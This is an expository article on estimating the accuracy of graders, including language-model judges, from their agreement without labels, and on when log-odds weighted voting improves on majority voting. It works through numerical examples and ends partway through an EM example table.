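# Estimating the accuracy of graders without correct labels, and when weighted voting then works

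## Graders, error rates and the best weights

A grader is anything that judges an answer as correct or incorrect, such as a language model that reads a solution, a program that checks a number against fixed rules, or a person with a marking scheme. Graders make mistakes, and some make far more than others. People usually measure a grader by comparing its verdicts with labels, the true verdicts on the same answers. Often there are no labels, because experts would have to write them. That takes time and money, and people tend to use automatic graders to avoid that work.

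When several graders judge the same answers, a statistician can estimate each grader's error rate from the pattern of agreement between them, without any correct labels, if their mistakes satisfy certain conditions. Someone who needs a single verdict from five graders can then use the error rates to give more weight to the graders that err less. Finding the best weights is easier than estimating the error rates, because it takes those rates as known, and it has an exact solution.

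### Where the problem comes from

The classic paper, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), considers the errors that enter patient records when clinicians write down what they observe. Its model estimates how often each observer errs even when nobody knows the patient's true response. Epidemiologists had a similar problem with diagnostic tests for diseases that lack a "gold standard", a test certain enough to check the others against. In political theory, *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) includes a theorem showing that, on a true-false exam with no answer key, scoring each candidate by how often he or she agrees with the majority approximates the true score.

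The same problem later arose in labelling data sets. Researchers paid crowds of online workers to vote on labels for images or sentences, without knowing which workers were careful. "Weak supervision" replaces the workers with many rough labelling rules written by engineers. Each rule votes on each training example, and a statistical model estimates how much to trust each rule.

The question has returned with language models, which produce answers much faster than people can check them. Developers therefore hand the checking to other models, either language-model judges, which follow a prompt and return a verdict, or reward models, which are trained to output a score for quality. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, assembled 33 such graders, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and had them pick out correct responses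 from a pool. Success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points between graders. Unlike a bad labelling rule, which an engineer can rewrite, a ready-made judge comes as it is, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out. The user's main remaining decision is how much the judge's vote should count.

### A table of votes with no labels

The data form a table with one row per answer and one column per grader. Each cell is "yes" if the grader accepts the answer as correct and "no" otherwise. A labelled data set would have one more column, showing whether each answer is actually correct.

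With only two graders, A and B, the table reduces to counts of the four possible combinations of votes. In the invented example below, with 250 answers, someone without labels can see the third column but not the last two.

| A's vote | B's vote | Answers | Correct (hidden) | Incorrect (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 84 | 72 | 12 |
| yes | no | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| no | yes | 56 | 8 | 48 |
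| no | no | 74 | 2 | 72 |
| Total | | 250 | 100 | 150 |

The class balance is the share of all answers that are correct, here 100 of 250 (40%). A grader's sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, which is 90 of 100 (90%) for A and 80 of 100 (80%) for B. Its specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects, which is 120 of 150 (80%) for A and 90 of 150 (60%) for B.

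Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be high even for a grader that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A grader that rejected everything would score 60% here, because 60% of the answers are wrong. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, would be 50%, which is chance level, compared with 85% for A and 70% for B. Some authors prefer the Youden index, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which carries the same information but puts chance level at zero. A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.4.

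Most of what follows relies on conditional independence. Graders are conditionally independent if, among answers with the same true verdict, knowing one grader's vote does not help to predict another's. A and B satisfy this exactly. B accepts 72 of the 90 correct answers that A accepts and 8 of the 10 that A rejects, which is 80% in both cases. B accepts 40% of the incorrect answers, whichever way A votes.

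Across the whole table, the two graders' votes are correlated. B accepts 70% of the answers that A accepts and only 43% of those that A rejects. Under conditional independence, this correlation arises only because both graders respond, imperfectly, to whether the answer is right. That is why their agreement carries information about their accuracy. In *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) expect the condition to hold roughly for advisers who have not communicated, or for algorithms that rest on different design principles or sources of information. The assumption is less safe for language models that learned from much the same text.

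### The best rule when the error rates are known

Suppose now that the user knows the class balance, written c, and each grader's sensitivity and specificity. Take one answer and its row of votes. Bayes' rule gives

P(correct | votes) = c × P(votes | correct) / P(votes)

and, for the opposite verdict,

P(incorrect | votes) = (1 − c) × P(votes | incorrect) / P(votes).

The denominator is awkward, because with dozens of graders almost every exact pattern of votes is too rare to count. Dividing one line by the other cancels it. Conditional independence then breaks the probability of the whole row into a product with one term per grader, which leaves

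odds that the answer is correct = c / (1 − c) × (one factor for each grader).

A yes vote contributes the factor sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is the rate at which the grader accepts correct answers divided by the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. A no vote contributes (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

When A and B both vote yes, the odds that the answer is correct are (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.9 / 0.2) × (0.8 / 0.4) = 6, which matches the 72 correct and 12 incorrect answers in the first row of the invented table. When A votes yes and B votes no, the odds are exactly 1, and that row has 18 correct and 18 incorrect answers, so no rule for combining the two votes can do better than chance on them.

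Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the rule becomes a weighted vote. Each grader adds or subtracts a fixed amount, the class balance adds a constant, and the user accepts the answer if the total is above zero. The vote is simplest when a grader's errors are symmetric, meaning that sensitivity and specificity both equal some accuracy p. A yes then adds the log-odds weight, log(p / (1 − p)), and a no subtracts it. If correct and incorrect answers are equally common, the constant is log 1 = 0.

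Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, derived the rule for groups whose members share a goal but differ in ability, such as the three department heads who manage a firm. They were not the first to find it. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, state the same theorem and acknowledge in a note that it was already known in pattern recognition and automata theory. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, identify the rule with naive Bayes, a standard classifier in machine learning.

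No other rule that uses the same votes can do better than this one, even if it isn't a weighted sum. This rule picks the more probable verdict for every possible row of votes, so any other rule must pick the less probable one for at least one row. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for language models that choose among K options, where the weight becomes log((K − 1)p / (1 − p)). With K = 2, this is the formula above.

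A grader's weight (in natural logarithms) rises slowly with accuracy at first and then steeply. It is 0 at an accuracy of 0.50, 0.41 at 0.60, 0.85 at 0.70, 1.39 at 0.80, 2.20 at 0.90 and 4.60 at 0.99. Below 0.50 the weight is negative, and the rule counts the grader's yes as evidence for no, so a grader with 30% accuracy is just as useful as one with 70%. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) keeps such negative weights in its ensemble of language models. Using a negative weight requires some confidence that the grader is below chance, which is hard to get without labels.

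A grader's weight depends only on its own accuracy, which Shapley and Grofman call counterintuitive. Grofman, Owen and Feld explain that a piece of evidence shifts the odds by the same factor in whatever order the pieces arrive, so the other votes don't change how much a given vote should count. A grader's influence on the verdict, however, also depends on the other graders' weights. A grader with a weight of 2.20 can decide every verdict in one panel and none in another.

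Real graders often have asymmetric errors. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe high false positive rates as a known weakness of judges and reward models, which accept too many wrong answers. For example, a lenient judge might have sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.60. Its yes adds log(0.95 / 0.40) = 0.87 to the total. Its no subtracts log(0.60 / 0.05) = 2.48, nearly three times as much, because it rarely rejects a correct answer. Suppose two symmetric graders of accuracy 0.75, whose votes count 1.10 each, accept an answer that the lenient judge rejects. With balanced classes, the total is 2.20 − 2.48 = −0.28, so the weighted vote rejects the answer. A user who based the lenient judge's weight on its balanced accuracy of 0.775 would have given it a weight of 1.24 and accepted the answer.

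The asymmetric rule is still linear in the votes. Parisi and colleagues write it as a sum in which each grader contributes a weighted vote plus a constant. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives the version for language-model judges, with the class balance in the intercept. Engineers have a rule of the same kind for merging the decisions of several sensors, with weights that come from each sensor's probabilities of a false alarm and of a miss. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* attributes this rule to Chair and Varshney.

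### Two panels of three

Weighted voting does not always improve on an unweighted ensemble, in which every grader counts equally and the majority wins. Suppose three conditionally independent graders have symmetric errors, the classes are balanced, and the graders' accuracies are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. Their weights are then 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. The two weaker graders have a combined weight of 2.23, just above the strongest grader's 2.20, so any two graders can outvote the third, and the weighted vote gives the same verdict as the plain majority on every answer.

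With accuracies of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.70, the weights are 2.94, 0.85 and 0.85. The two weaker graders' weights add up to only 1.69, so those graders can never outvote the strongest. For each way the votes can split, the table gives the percentage of all answers on which the larger side is right and the percentage on which it is wrong.

| Votes | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70: right | wrong | 0.95, 0.70, 0.70: right | wrong |
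|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 50.40 | 0.60 | 46.55 | 0.45 |
| Third grader dissents | 21.60 | 1.40 | 19.95 | 1.05 |
| Second grader dissents | 12.60 | 2.40 | 19.95 | 1.05 |
| Strongest grader dissents | 5.60 | 5.40 | 2.45 | 8.55 |
| Total | 90.20 | 9.80 | 88.90 | 11.10 |

The best voting rule depends on who is right more often when both weaker graders disagree with the strongest. In the panel with accuracies of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, such disagreements include 5.6% of all answers where the weaker pair is right and 5.4% where the strongest grader is, so the best rule sides with the pair. The panel scores 90.2%, 0.2 points above its best member. In the 0.95, 0.70, 0.70 panel, the corresponding figures are 2.45% for the pair and 8.55% for the strongest grader. A majority vote still sides with the pair and scores 88.9%. The weighted vote sides with the strongest grader and gains 6.1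 points, but the resulting 95% is that grader's own accuracy, because the other two votes have no effect.

When votes are weighted by log-odds, one grader decides every outcome once its weight reaches the sum of the others' weights. Ai and colleagues show that in every other case the weighted vote is strictly more accurate than any single grader. If the other two graders have accuracies of 0.80 and 0.70, the third needs an accuracy of 0.903 to decide every outcome, so the 0.90 grader is just below the threshold. If the other two are both at 0.70, the threshold is 0.845.

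Shapley and Grofman give a pair of examples in which improving the weakest member of a panel changes the best voting rule. With accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the best rule is to follow the 0.70 member, which gives 70% accuracy against 67.3% for majority vote. If the weakest member's accuracy rises from 0.55 to 0.65, only that member's weight changes, but plain majority becomes the best rule, at 71.9%.

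For three graders better than chance, then, the choice is between majority voting and following the best grader. *Ranking of weighted majority rules* treats these as the two extremes of the family of weighted votes, and larger panels have rules in between. In *Small Panels of Experts in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1983), Nitzan and Paroush count three relevant rules for four members and seven for five. Another of Shapley and Grofman's examples uses an intermediate rule that beats both extremes. The five members have accuracies of 0.90, 0.90, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.60. The best member alone scores 90.0%, the majority 87.7% and the weighted vote 92.7%. The weighted vote follows the two strong members when they agree, and the majority of the three weak ones when they don't. Majority voting scores five points lower because the three weak members outvote both strong ones on about one answer in twenty,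 and they are wrong on 96% of those.

Weights help only when graders' accuracies differ enough for a minority to outvote the majority, and when such splits occur often enough to matter. Ai and colleagues note that the majority vote is already optimal when graders are equally accurate, and give repeated samples from one model as an example. *AGORA* (2026) weights language-model judges by their estimated reliability, and it gains more over a plain mean when the judges' reliabilities vary more.

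Grofman and colleagues remark, citing work that was unpublished at the time, that optimal weights add little to simple majority in large groups. If errors are independent, a simple majority of fifteen graders who are each 70% accurate is already right 95% of the time, which leaves little room for weights to help. Panels of language models seldom get that benefit from size, because they tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

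The panels above have balanced classes, and the comparison changes when the classes are unbalanced. Suppose that only 20% of answers are correct, as might happen with hard problems. The constant in the rule is then log(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39, which lowers the score of every answer. In the 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 panel with balanced classes, yes votes from the two weaker graders outweighed a no from the strongest by 0.04. With the new constant, the total is −1.35, so the rule rejects the answer. Majority voting still scores 90.2%, while the full Bayes rule scores 93.4%, even though the graders' accuracies and weights are the same as before. Most of the literature on voting sets the class balance to one half for convenience. A user of real graders has to estimate it, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues do so from a small labelled sample, 1% of their test set.

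The other inputs, the sensitivities and specificities, need not be exact. For the panel with two members at 0.90 and three at 0.60, Shapley and Grofman show that the weights (0.47, 0.47, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) and (0.26, 0.26, 0.16, 0.16, 0.16) produce identical verdicts, because the verdicts depend only on which coalitions win. Near a point where the best rule changes, a small error changes the rule used, but the competing rules are almost equally good there. A user who overrated the 0.90 grader at 0.92 would follow it alone and lose 0.2 points.

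## Recovering accuracies from how often graders agree

Log-odds weights require each grader's error rates, and without labels the votes are the only evidence of those rates. Two graders who are usually right must usually agree, while a grader who votes by tossing a fair coin agrees with any other grader half the time.

Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from this intuition and add logical constraints between tasks. If two classifiers put an item into mutually exclusive categories, at least one is wrong. On four real data sets, their estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracies. Such constraints are seldom available when people grade answers as correct or incorrect, so the estimates have to rely on agreement alone, which usually requires at least three graders.

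### Counting the unknowns

With two graders, the frequencies of the four vote combinations add up to 100%, so the data provide only three independent numbers. There are five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the class balance. Many pairs of graders therefore fit the same data. Even with balanced classes and symmetric errors, two graders who agree on 74% of answers could have accuracies of 0.90 and 0.80, or of 0.98 and 0.75.

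With a third grader, there are eight possible vote patterns and therefore seven independent frequencies, while the number of unknowns rises by only two, to seven. In general, R graders give 2^R − 1 independent frequencies and 2R + 1 unknowns.

| Design | Observable numbers | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two graders, one set of answers | 3 | 5 |
| Three graders, one set of answers | 7 | 7 |
| Four graders, one set of answers | 15 | 9 |
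| Two graders, two sets of answers | 6 | 6 |

The number of unknowns stays this low only if the graders are conditionally independent. Otherwise, each vote pattern could have any frequency among the correct answers and any frequency among the incorrect ones, so three graders would leave 15 unknowns.

The last row of the table shows an alternative from epidemiology. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) used only two tests but gave them to two populations with different rates of disease. Each population supplies three numbers, for a total of six. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns, made up of four error rates and two disease rates.

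Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. The data covered 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 in a study at a Missouri sanatorium. Hui and Walter estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. The Missouri researchers had measured the miss rates directly in 362 patients with tuberculosis proven by culture, and found 3.0% for the Mantoux test and 3.3% for the Tine test. The estimates agree well with these measurements, although the check is not wholly independent because the Missouri study also supplied one of the two data sets.

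A user with only two graders could try the same design on answers from a strong and a weak language model, or on easy and hard questions. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, warn that the method can perform very poorly when the two populations have similar disease rates. They also stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population. Pairing easy questions with hard ones reduces the first problem by making the class balances more different, but it worsens the second by making a grader less likely to err equally often on both sets.

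### Three graders with symmetric errors

The calculation is simplest when the classes are balanced and each grader's errors are symmetric. If votes and true verdicts are both coded as +1 for yes and −1 for no, a grader's vote multiplied by the true verdict is +1 when the grader is right and −1 when wrong. For a grader of accuracy p, this product averages p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This average is the grader's advantage, a, which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect grader. With symmetric errors, it equals the Youden index.

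Now take two graders, i and j. The truth multiplied by itself is always 1, so

vote i × vote j = (vote i × truth) × (vote j × truth).

If the graders err independently, the average of the right-hand side is the product of the two averages:

average of (vote i × vote j) = a_i × a_j.

The left-hand side requires no labels. The product of two votes is +1 when the graders agree and −1 when they disagree, so its average is twice the agreement rate minus one.

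Suppose that graders 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, graders 1 and 3 on 66%, and graders 2 and 3 on 62%. The average products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, which gives three equations:

a₁a₂ = 0.48, a₁a₃ = 0.32, a₂a₃ = 0.24.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels a₂ and a₃:

a₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So a₁ = 0.8, and the other equations give a₂ = 0.6 and a₃ = 0.4. Accuracy is (1 + a) / 2, so the three accuracies are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70.

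Agreement with grader 3 shows how graders 1 and 2 compare. The average product with grader 3 is 0.32 for grader 1 and 0.24 for grader 2, so grader 1's advantage must be 0.32 / 0.24 = 4/3 of grader 2's. The product of their advantages, 0.48, then determines the size of each. This works even though grader 3 is the weakest of the three, as long as grader 3 is not at chance.

### Asymmetric errors and unbalanced classes

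Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, solve the general problem, in which sensitivity and specificity differ and the class balance is unknown. To follow their method with numbers, take the invented graders A (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.80) and B (0.80 and 0.60), and add a strict third grader, C, with sensitivity 0.60 and specificity 0.90. Of 2,500 answers, 40% are correct. Someone without labels sees only these counts:

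| A | B | C | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 444 |
| yes | yes | no | 396 |
| yes | no | yes | 126 |
| yes | no | no | 234 |
| no | yes | yes | 96 |
| no | yes | no | 464 |
| no | no | yes | 84 |
| no | no | no | 656 |

With votes written as +1 and −1, the average votes are −0.04 for A, 0.12 for B and −0.40 for C. The covariance of two graders' votes is the average product of their votes minus the product of their average votes. It is 0.2688 for A and B, 0.3360 for A and C, and 0.1920 for B and C.

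Under conditional independence, all of this covariance comes from the difference between correct and incorrect answers. A grader's average vote is 2 × sensitivity − 1 on correct answers and 1 − 2 × specificity on incorrect ones, and the gap between these is twice the Youden index, J. With class balance c, the covariance is therefore c(1 − c) × 2J_i × 2J_j. Jaffe and colleagues use the class imbalance b, the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, which is −0.2 here. In that notation,

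covariance of i and j = (1 − b²) × J_i × J_j.

The covariance of any two graders is again the product of their values of v = J√(1 − b²), so the method for three symmetric graders works here too. For A, v² = 0.2688 × 0.3360 / 0.1920, so v = 0.686. The same calculation gives 0.392 for B and 0.490 for C. Because all three values contain the same unknown factor, √(1 − b²), we can use them to rank the graders by balanced accuracy (A, then C, then B), but not to calculate their balanced accuracies.

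**The class balance.** The missing factor comes from a third-order moment. This is the average, over all answers, of the product of three differences, each being one grader's vote minus that grader's average vote. The moment is positive if correct answers are the minority, because the votes then move together far above their averages on the few correct answers and a shorter distance below them on the many incorrect ones, and it is negative if correct answers are the majority. It equals −2b(1 − b²) × J_A × J_B × J_C, which is 0.0538 here.

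Dividing by the product of the three v's removes the Youden indices and leaves α = −2b / √(1 − b²) = 0.408. Solving for b gives

b = −α / √(4 + α²) = −0.2,

which is a class balance of 40%. The Youden indices follow as v / √(1 − b²), which gives 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5.

**Sensitivity and specificity.** The average votes, written μ, supply the last three numbers. A grader's overall average is a weighted mean of the averages on correct and incorrect answers, which lie 2J apart. The average on correct answers is therefore above μ by 2J times the share of incorrect answers, (1 − b) / 2. The average on incorrect answers is below μ by 2J times the share of correct ones, (1 + b) / 2. This gives

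2 × sensitivity − 1 = μ + (1 − b)J

1 − 2 × specificity = μ − (1 + b)J.

Replacing J with v / √((1 − b)(1 + b)) and rearranging gives

sensitivity = ½ [1 + μ + v √((1 − b) / (1 + b))]

specificity = ½ [1 − μ + v √((1 + b) / (1 − b))].

For A, the two formulas give ½(1 − 0.04 + 0.84) = 0.90 and ½(1 + 0.04 + 0.56) = 0.80, as they should.

The fractions under the two roots are inverses of each other, as Jaffe and colleagues print them. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which applies the estimator to language-model graders, has (1 − b) / (1 + b) in both formulas. This makes no difference when the classes are balanced, but in the example it would change the specificities from 0.80, 0.60 and 0.90 to 0.94, 0.68 and 1.00. A specificity of 1.00 would mean that C never accepts a wrong answer, so a yes from C would override any votes from A and B. It may be only a misprint, but anyone who programs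 the method from that preprint should correct it.

Ignoring the asymmetry also gives wrong accuracies. The simple formula for symmetric errors works at any class balance, because a grader with symmetric errors is right equally often on correct and incorrect answers. But applied to the average products for the pairs AB, AC and BC (0.264, 0.352 and 0.144), it gives accuracies of 0.90, 0.66 and 0.72 for A, B and C, when the true ones are 0.84, 0.68 and 0.78.

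Jaffe and colleagues offer a second way to find the class balance. They try many values of b, compute the sensitivities and specificities each implies, and keep the value that makes the observed votes most probable. In their simulations, this was more accurate than using the third-order moment.

### The spectral method for larger panels

With 33 graders there are 528 pairs, and each pair gives an estimate of the product of two unknown numbers. Parisi and colleagues, whose method Jaffe and colleagues extend, use all the pairs at once. They arrange the covariances in a square matrix with one row and one column for each grader. Every entry off the diagonal is v_i × v_j. A matrix whose entries all have this form is called rank-one, because a single list of numbers generates all of it.

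The diagonal doesn't fit the pattern because it holds the variance of each grader's own votes, which depends only on how often that grader says yes. Parisi and colleagues therefore replace it. The logarithm of v_i × v_j is a sum of two logarithms, so each pair of graders gives one linear equation. They find the values that best fit all the equations and use them to calculate the new diagonal entries, v_i². They then compute the leading eigenvector of the repaired matrix, the list of numbers whose pairwise products, up to a common scale, best reproduce the matrix. Each grader's entry is proportional to the grader's Youden index, so sorting the entries ranks the graders.

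Parisi and colleagues tested the ranking on simulated panels of 100 independent graders who judged 600 items, with balanced accuracies spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8. The best grader ranked first in at least 80% of runs and in the top five in more than 99%. Even correct labels for all 600 items would not identify the best grader with certainty, because each grader's measured score would still contain some error.

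The same eigenvector can supply the weights for combining the graders' verdicts, a rule that Parisi and colleagues call the Spectral Meta-Learner. The rule relies on an approximation that holds for symmetric graders close to chance, whose log-odds weight is almost exactly twice their advantage. At an accuracy of 0.60, the log-odds weight is 0.41 and twice the advantage is 0.40. The two values are 2.20 and 1.60 at an accuracy of 0.90, and 4.60 and 1.96 at 0.99, so the eigenvector gives very good graders too little weight. In a panel with accuracies of 0.99, 0.80 and 0.80, a vote with log-odds weights always follows the best grader and is 99% accurate. The eigenvector weights are proportional to 0.98, 0.60 and 0.60, so the two weaker graders can outvote the best one, and accuracy falls to 95.7%.

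Jaffe and colleagues fix this by putting the estimated sensitivities and specificities into the full Bayes rule. They compared the two rules on a task of telling gamma rays from background noise, with 19,000 items and ten classifiers, each trained on 200 labelled examples. The full rule's balanced accuracy was about two points higher on average, and it was higher in all 30 repetitions. Both rules did much better than majority voting.

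### The mirror-image solution

The equations always have a second solution, in which every true verdict is reversed. In the three-grader example, advantages of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 give the same products as 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, because the minus signs cancel in pairs. The votes therefore fit accuracies of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 with reversed verdicts as well as they fit 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 with the original ones. In the general case, the reversal also turns a class balance of 40% into 60%, and each grader's sensitivity becomes one minus the old specificity, and vice versa. More answers or more graders don't help, because both solutions give the same frequency for every pattern of votes.

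In *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2024) shows that only these two solutions are possible when three graders make independent errors. The user must use outside knowledge to choose between them. Jaffe and colleagues assume that more than half of the graders are better than chance. Corrada-Emmanuel picks the solution in which the graders' accuracies on the two classes have the larger sum. Hui and Walter need only one test that they trust to be better than chance.

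These rules can disagree. If one grader has a Youden index of 0.9 and two others have −0.2 each, the majority rule picks the reversed world, while the total favors the real one. With indices of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.5, the majority rule picks the real world and the total favors the reversed one. Users who are sure that one particular grader is better than chance can use that grader to choose between the worlds, without assuming anything about the rest.

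### Independence and a stable population

Later steps of the calculation require more independence. The covariances require only that every pair of graders be conditionally independent. The third-order moment requires every three graders to be jointly conditionally independent. The search over values of b and the Bayes rule that combines the votes both require this of the whole panel.

Corrada-Emmanuel deliberately built classifiers with nearly independent errors. The task was to predict from US census records whether a person had a job. Four neural networks learned from separate sets of records and looked at different features of each person, which brought the correlation between their errors down to about 0.02. Three of them then labelled 20,000 new records. The published vote counts give the following comparison, in percent:

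| Network | Accuracy on the rarer label: estimated | true | Accuracy on the commoner label: estimated | true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 89.2 | 89.8 |
| 2 | 61.2 | 60.1 | 70.1 | 70.3 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 68.7 | 71.3 | 71.2 |

Five of the six estimates are within 1.3 points of the truth, and the sixth is 6.3 points too high. The rarer label applied to 2,000 records, but the method estimated 1,776. The shortfall of 224 is 11% of the rarer group but only about 1% of the more common one, so it distorts the rates for the rarer label much more. Treating the majority vote as the truth would have given 3,583 records with the rarer label.

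Using the estimates to choose labels reduced the error rate to 8.6%, from 15.0% with majority voting. When two networks chose the rarer label and one dissented, the estimates implied that the dissenter was more likely to be right, and it usually was. Part of the gain comes from knowing that one label is rare, since always choosing the more common label would give 10% errors.

The method has done worse when the graders are ready-made language models, which users can't train on separate data. Lee and colleagues used the original estimator of Jaffe and colleagues, with its Bayes rule, to select correct responses, and it did worse than an unweighted ensemble in 7 of 10 settings. They blame the independence assumptions, and they found that the graders' scores were correlated even among responses with the same true verdict.

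The method also assumes that all the items come from one stable population, so that each average converges to a single value. Lee and colleagues can take one question at a time and treat a model's sampled responses to it as the population. This avoids mixing easy and hard questions, but it leaves only that question's responses as items. With 100 responses, each average product of votes has a standard error of up to 0.1.

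*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) handles populations that change over time, such as a stream of video, by re-estimating the accuracies from a moving window of recent items. In the paper's simulations, the window worked better than using all the data when the population changed a lot, but worse when it changed little.

### Sampling error

The examples with exact agreement rates hide the fact that a user has only a finite number of answers. The error in each estimate shrinks with the square root of that number, so four times as many answers halve it. Labelled data obey the same rule, but the unlabelled estimates start from a larger error. For the panel with accuracies of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, a standard approximation gives these standard errors, in percentage points, for 1,000 answers:

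| Accuracy | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.80 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.70 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The best grader's accuracy is the hardest to estimate without labels, even though it is the easiest to estimate with them. This is because the formula for the best grader divides by the product of the two weaker graders' advantages, which is the smallest of the three pairwise products. Estimating the best grader's accuracy as precisely as 1,000 labelled answers allow would take about 7,000 unlabelled ones.

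The division becomes a serious problem when graders are close to chance. Suppose the accuracies are 0.90, 0.55 and 0.55. The two weak graders have advantages of 0.1, so the average product of their votes is only 0.01. With 1,000 answers, the standard error of that average is 0.032, three times its true value. The average is then negative in more than a third of samples, and the formula requires the square root of a negative number. Fu and colleagues' algorithm drops the minus sign, so it always gives a number, but that number may not be meaningful. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value would take about a million answers. If one of the graders is exactly at chance, no amount of data is enough, because the equations no longer determine the other two accuracies separately.

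More generally, halving the advantages of two weak graders divides their product by four, so keeping the same relative precision takes about sixteen times as many answers. Fu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the total error of their estimates that grows with the fifth power of 1/a, where a is the smallest advantage in the panel. This limit describes the worst case, and typical errors may be much smaller, but it also suggests that accuracies are harder to estimate when graders are weak.

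The class balance is even harder to estimate, because its formula divides by a product of three Youden indices. With balanced classes and three symmetric graders of accuracy 0.70, the share of correct answers estimated from 1,000 answers has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, compared with 1.6 if those answers were labeled. Jaffe and colleagues find that the error falls as the panel grows, and they note that the class balance is sometimes known from other sources, as when epidemiologists know how common a disease is. Such outside figures are worth looking for when the panel is small or the graders are weak, because an error in the class balance carries over to every estimated sensitivity and specificity.

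Larger panels also make the accuracies easier to estimate, because the estimates need not depend on one unlucky division. In a panel of 33, each grader belongs to 496 different groups of three, and each group gives a separate estimate of that grader's accuracy. Fu and colleagues take the mean or median over all groups. When they used randomly chosen single groups instead, performance fell by 23.8 points on average, although the best single groups did as well as the full set. The eigenvector method also uses all the pairs of graders. Parisi and colleagues show that its error is inversely proportional to the leading eigenvalue, which is 1 − b² times the sum of the squared Youden indices. Every informative grader increases this sum and so reduces the error in the estimates for the others, while a grader at chance adds nothing to it.

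### Triplets in weak supervision

Engineers who combine rough labelling rules use the same equations, but their rules often abstain, and some depend on each other because they use the same dictionary or data source. In *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision*, Ratner, Hancock and colleagues (2018) ask the user for a graph that links the dependent rules. The entry for any two unlinked rules must then be zero in the inverse of the covariance matrix of all the votes and the unseen true label. A program can use these zeros to fill in the part of the matrix that involves the true label, which contains the accuracies. Some graphs leave more than one solution, so the software checks for this and warns the user.

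Ratner and colleagues used the resulting labels to train models for three text tasks, and these were on average 6.8 points more accurate than models trained on majority-vote labels. The graph has to come from the user or from a separate statistical estimate, and if it is wrong, the estimated accuracies can be wrong too.

Fu and colleagues calculate the accuracies directly from groups of three rules that have no links among them. Each group requires only a few multiplications and a square root, so their program estimated the parameters 170 times faster on average than earlier methods, which improve a guess step by step.

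They compared models trained on their method's labels with models trained on majority-vote labels on seven tasks, using the F1 score, which combines the share of actual positives found with the share of positive predictions that are right. Their method gained 0.5 to 4.0 points on the four tasks where 32% to 53% of examples were positive, and 30 to 34 points on the three where 3% to 12% were positive. Their model also takes the class balance from the user and allows for abstentions, so better accuracy weights are probably not the only reason for the large gains on rare classes.

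## Fitting by maximum likelihood, and extensions to rankings and open answers

The moment estimators reduce the votes to averages over single graders, pairs and triples. Maximum likelihood instead uses each complete row of votes to find the class balance and error rates that would make the observed table most probable. No formula gives these values directly, so Dawid and Skene approximate them iteratively with expectation–maximization (EM). EM starts from a guess about the true verdicts and uses it to estimate the class balance and each grader's error rates. It then applies Bayes' rule to those estimates to compute the probability of each verdict, and repeats the two steps.

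Each grader's error rates form a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true verdict and one column for each possible vote. For yes-or-no votes, it contains only the sensitivity, the specificity and their complements.

### Two rounds on six answers

In the invented example below, the starting guess for each answer is the share of graders who accept it. The last columns give the estimated probability that the answer is correct after one round, two rounds and many rounds.

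| Answer | A | B | C | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 3 | no | yes | no | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4 | no | no | yes | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 5 | no | no | no | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
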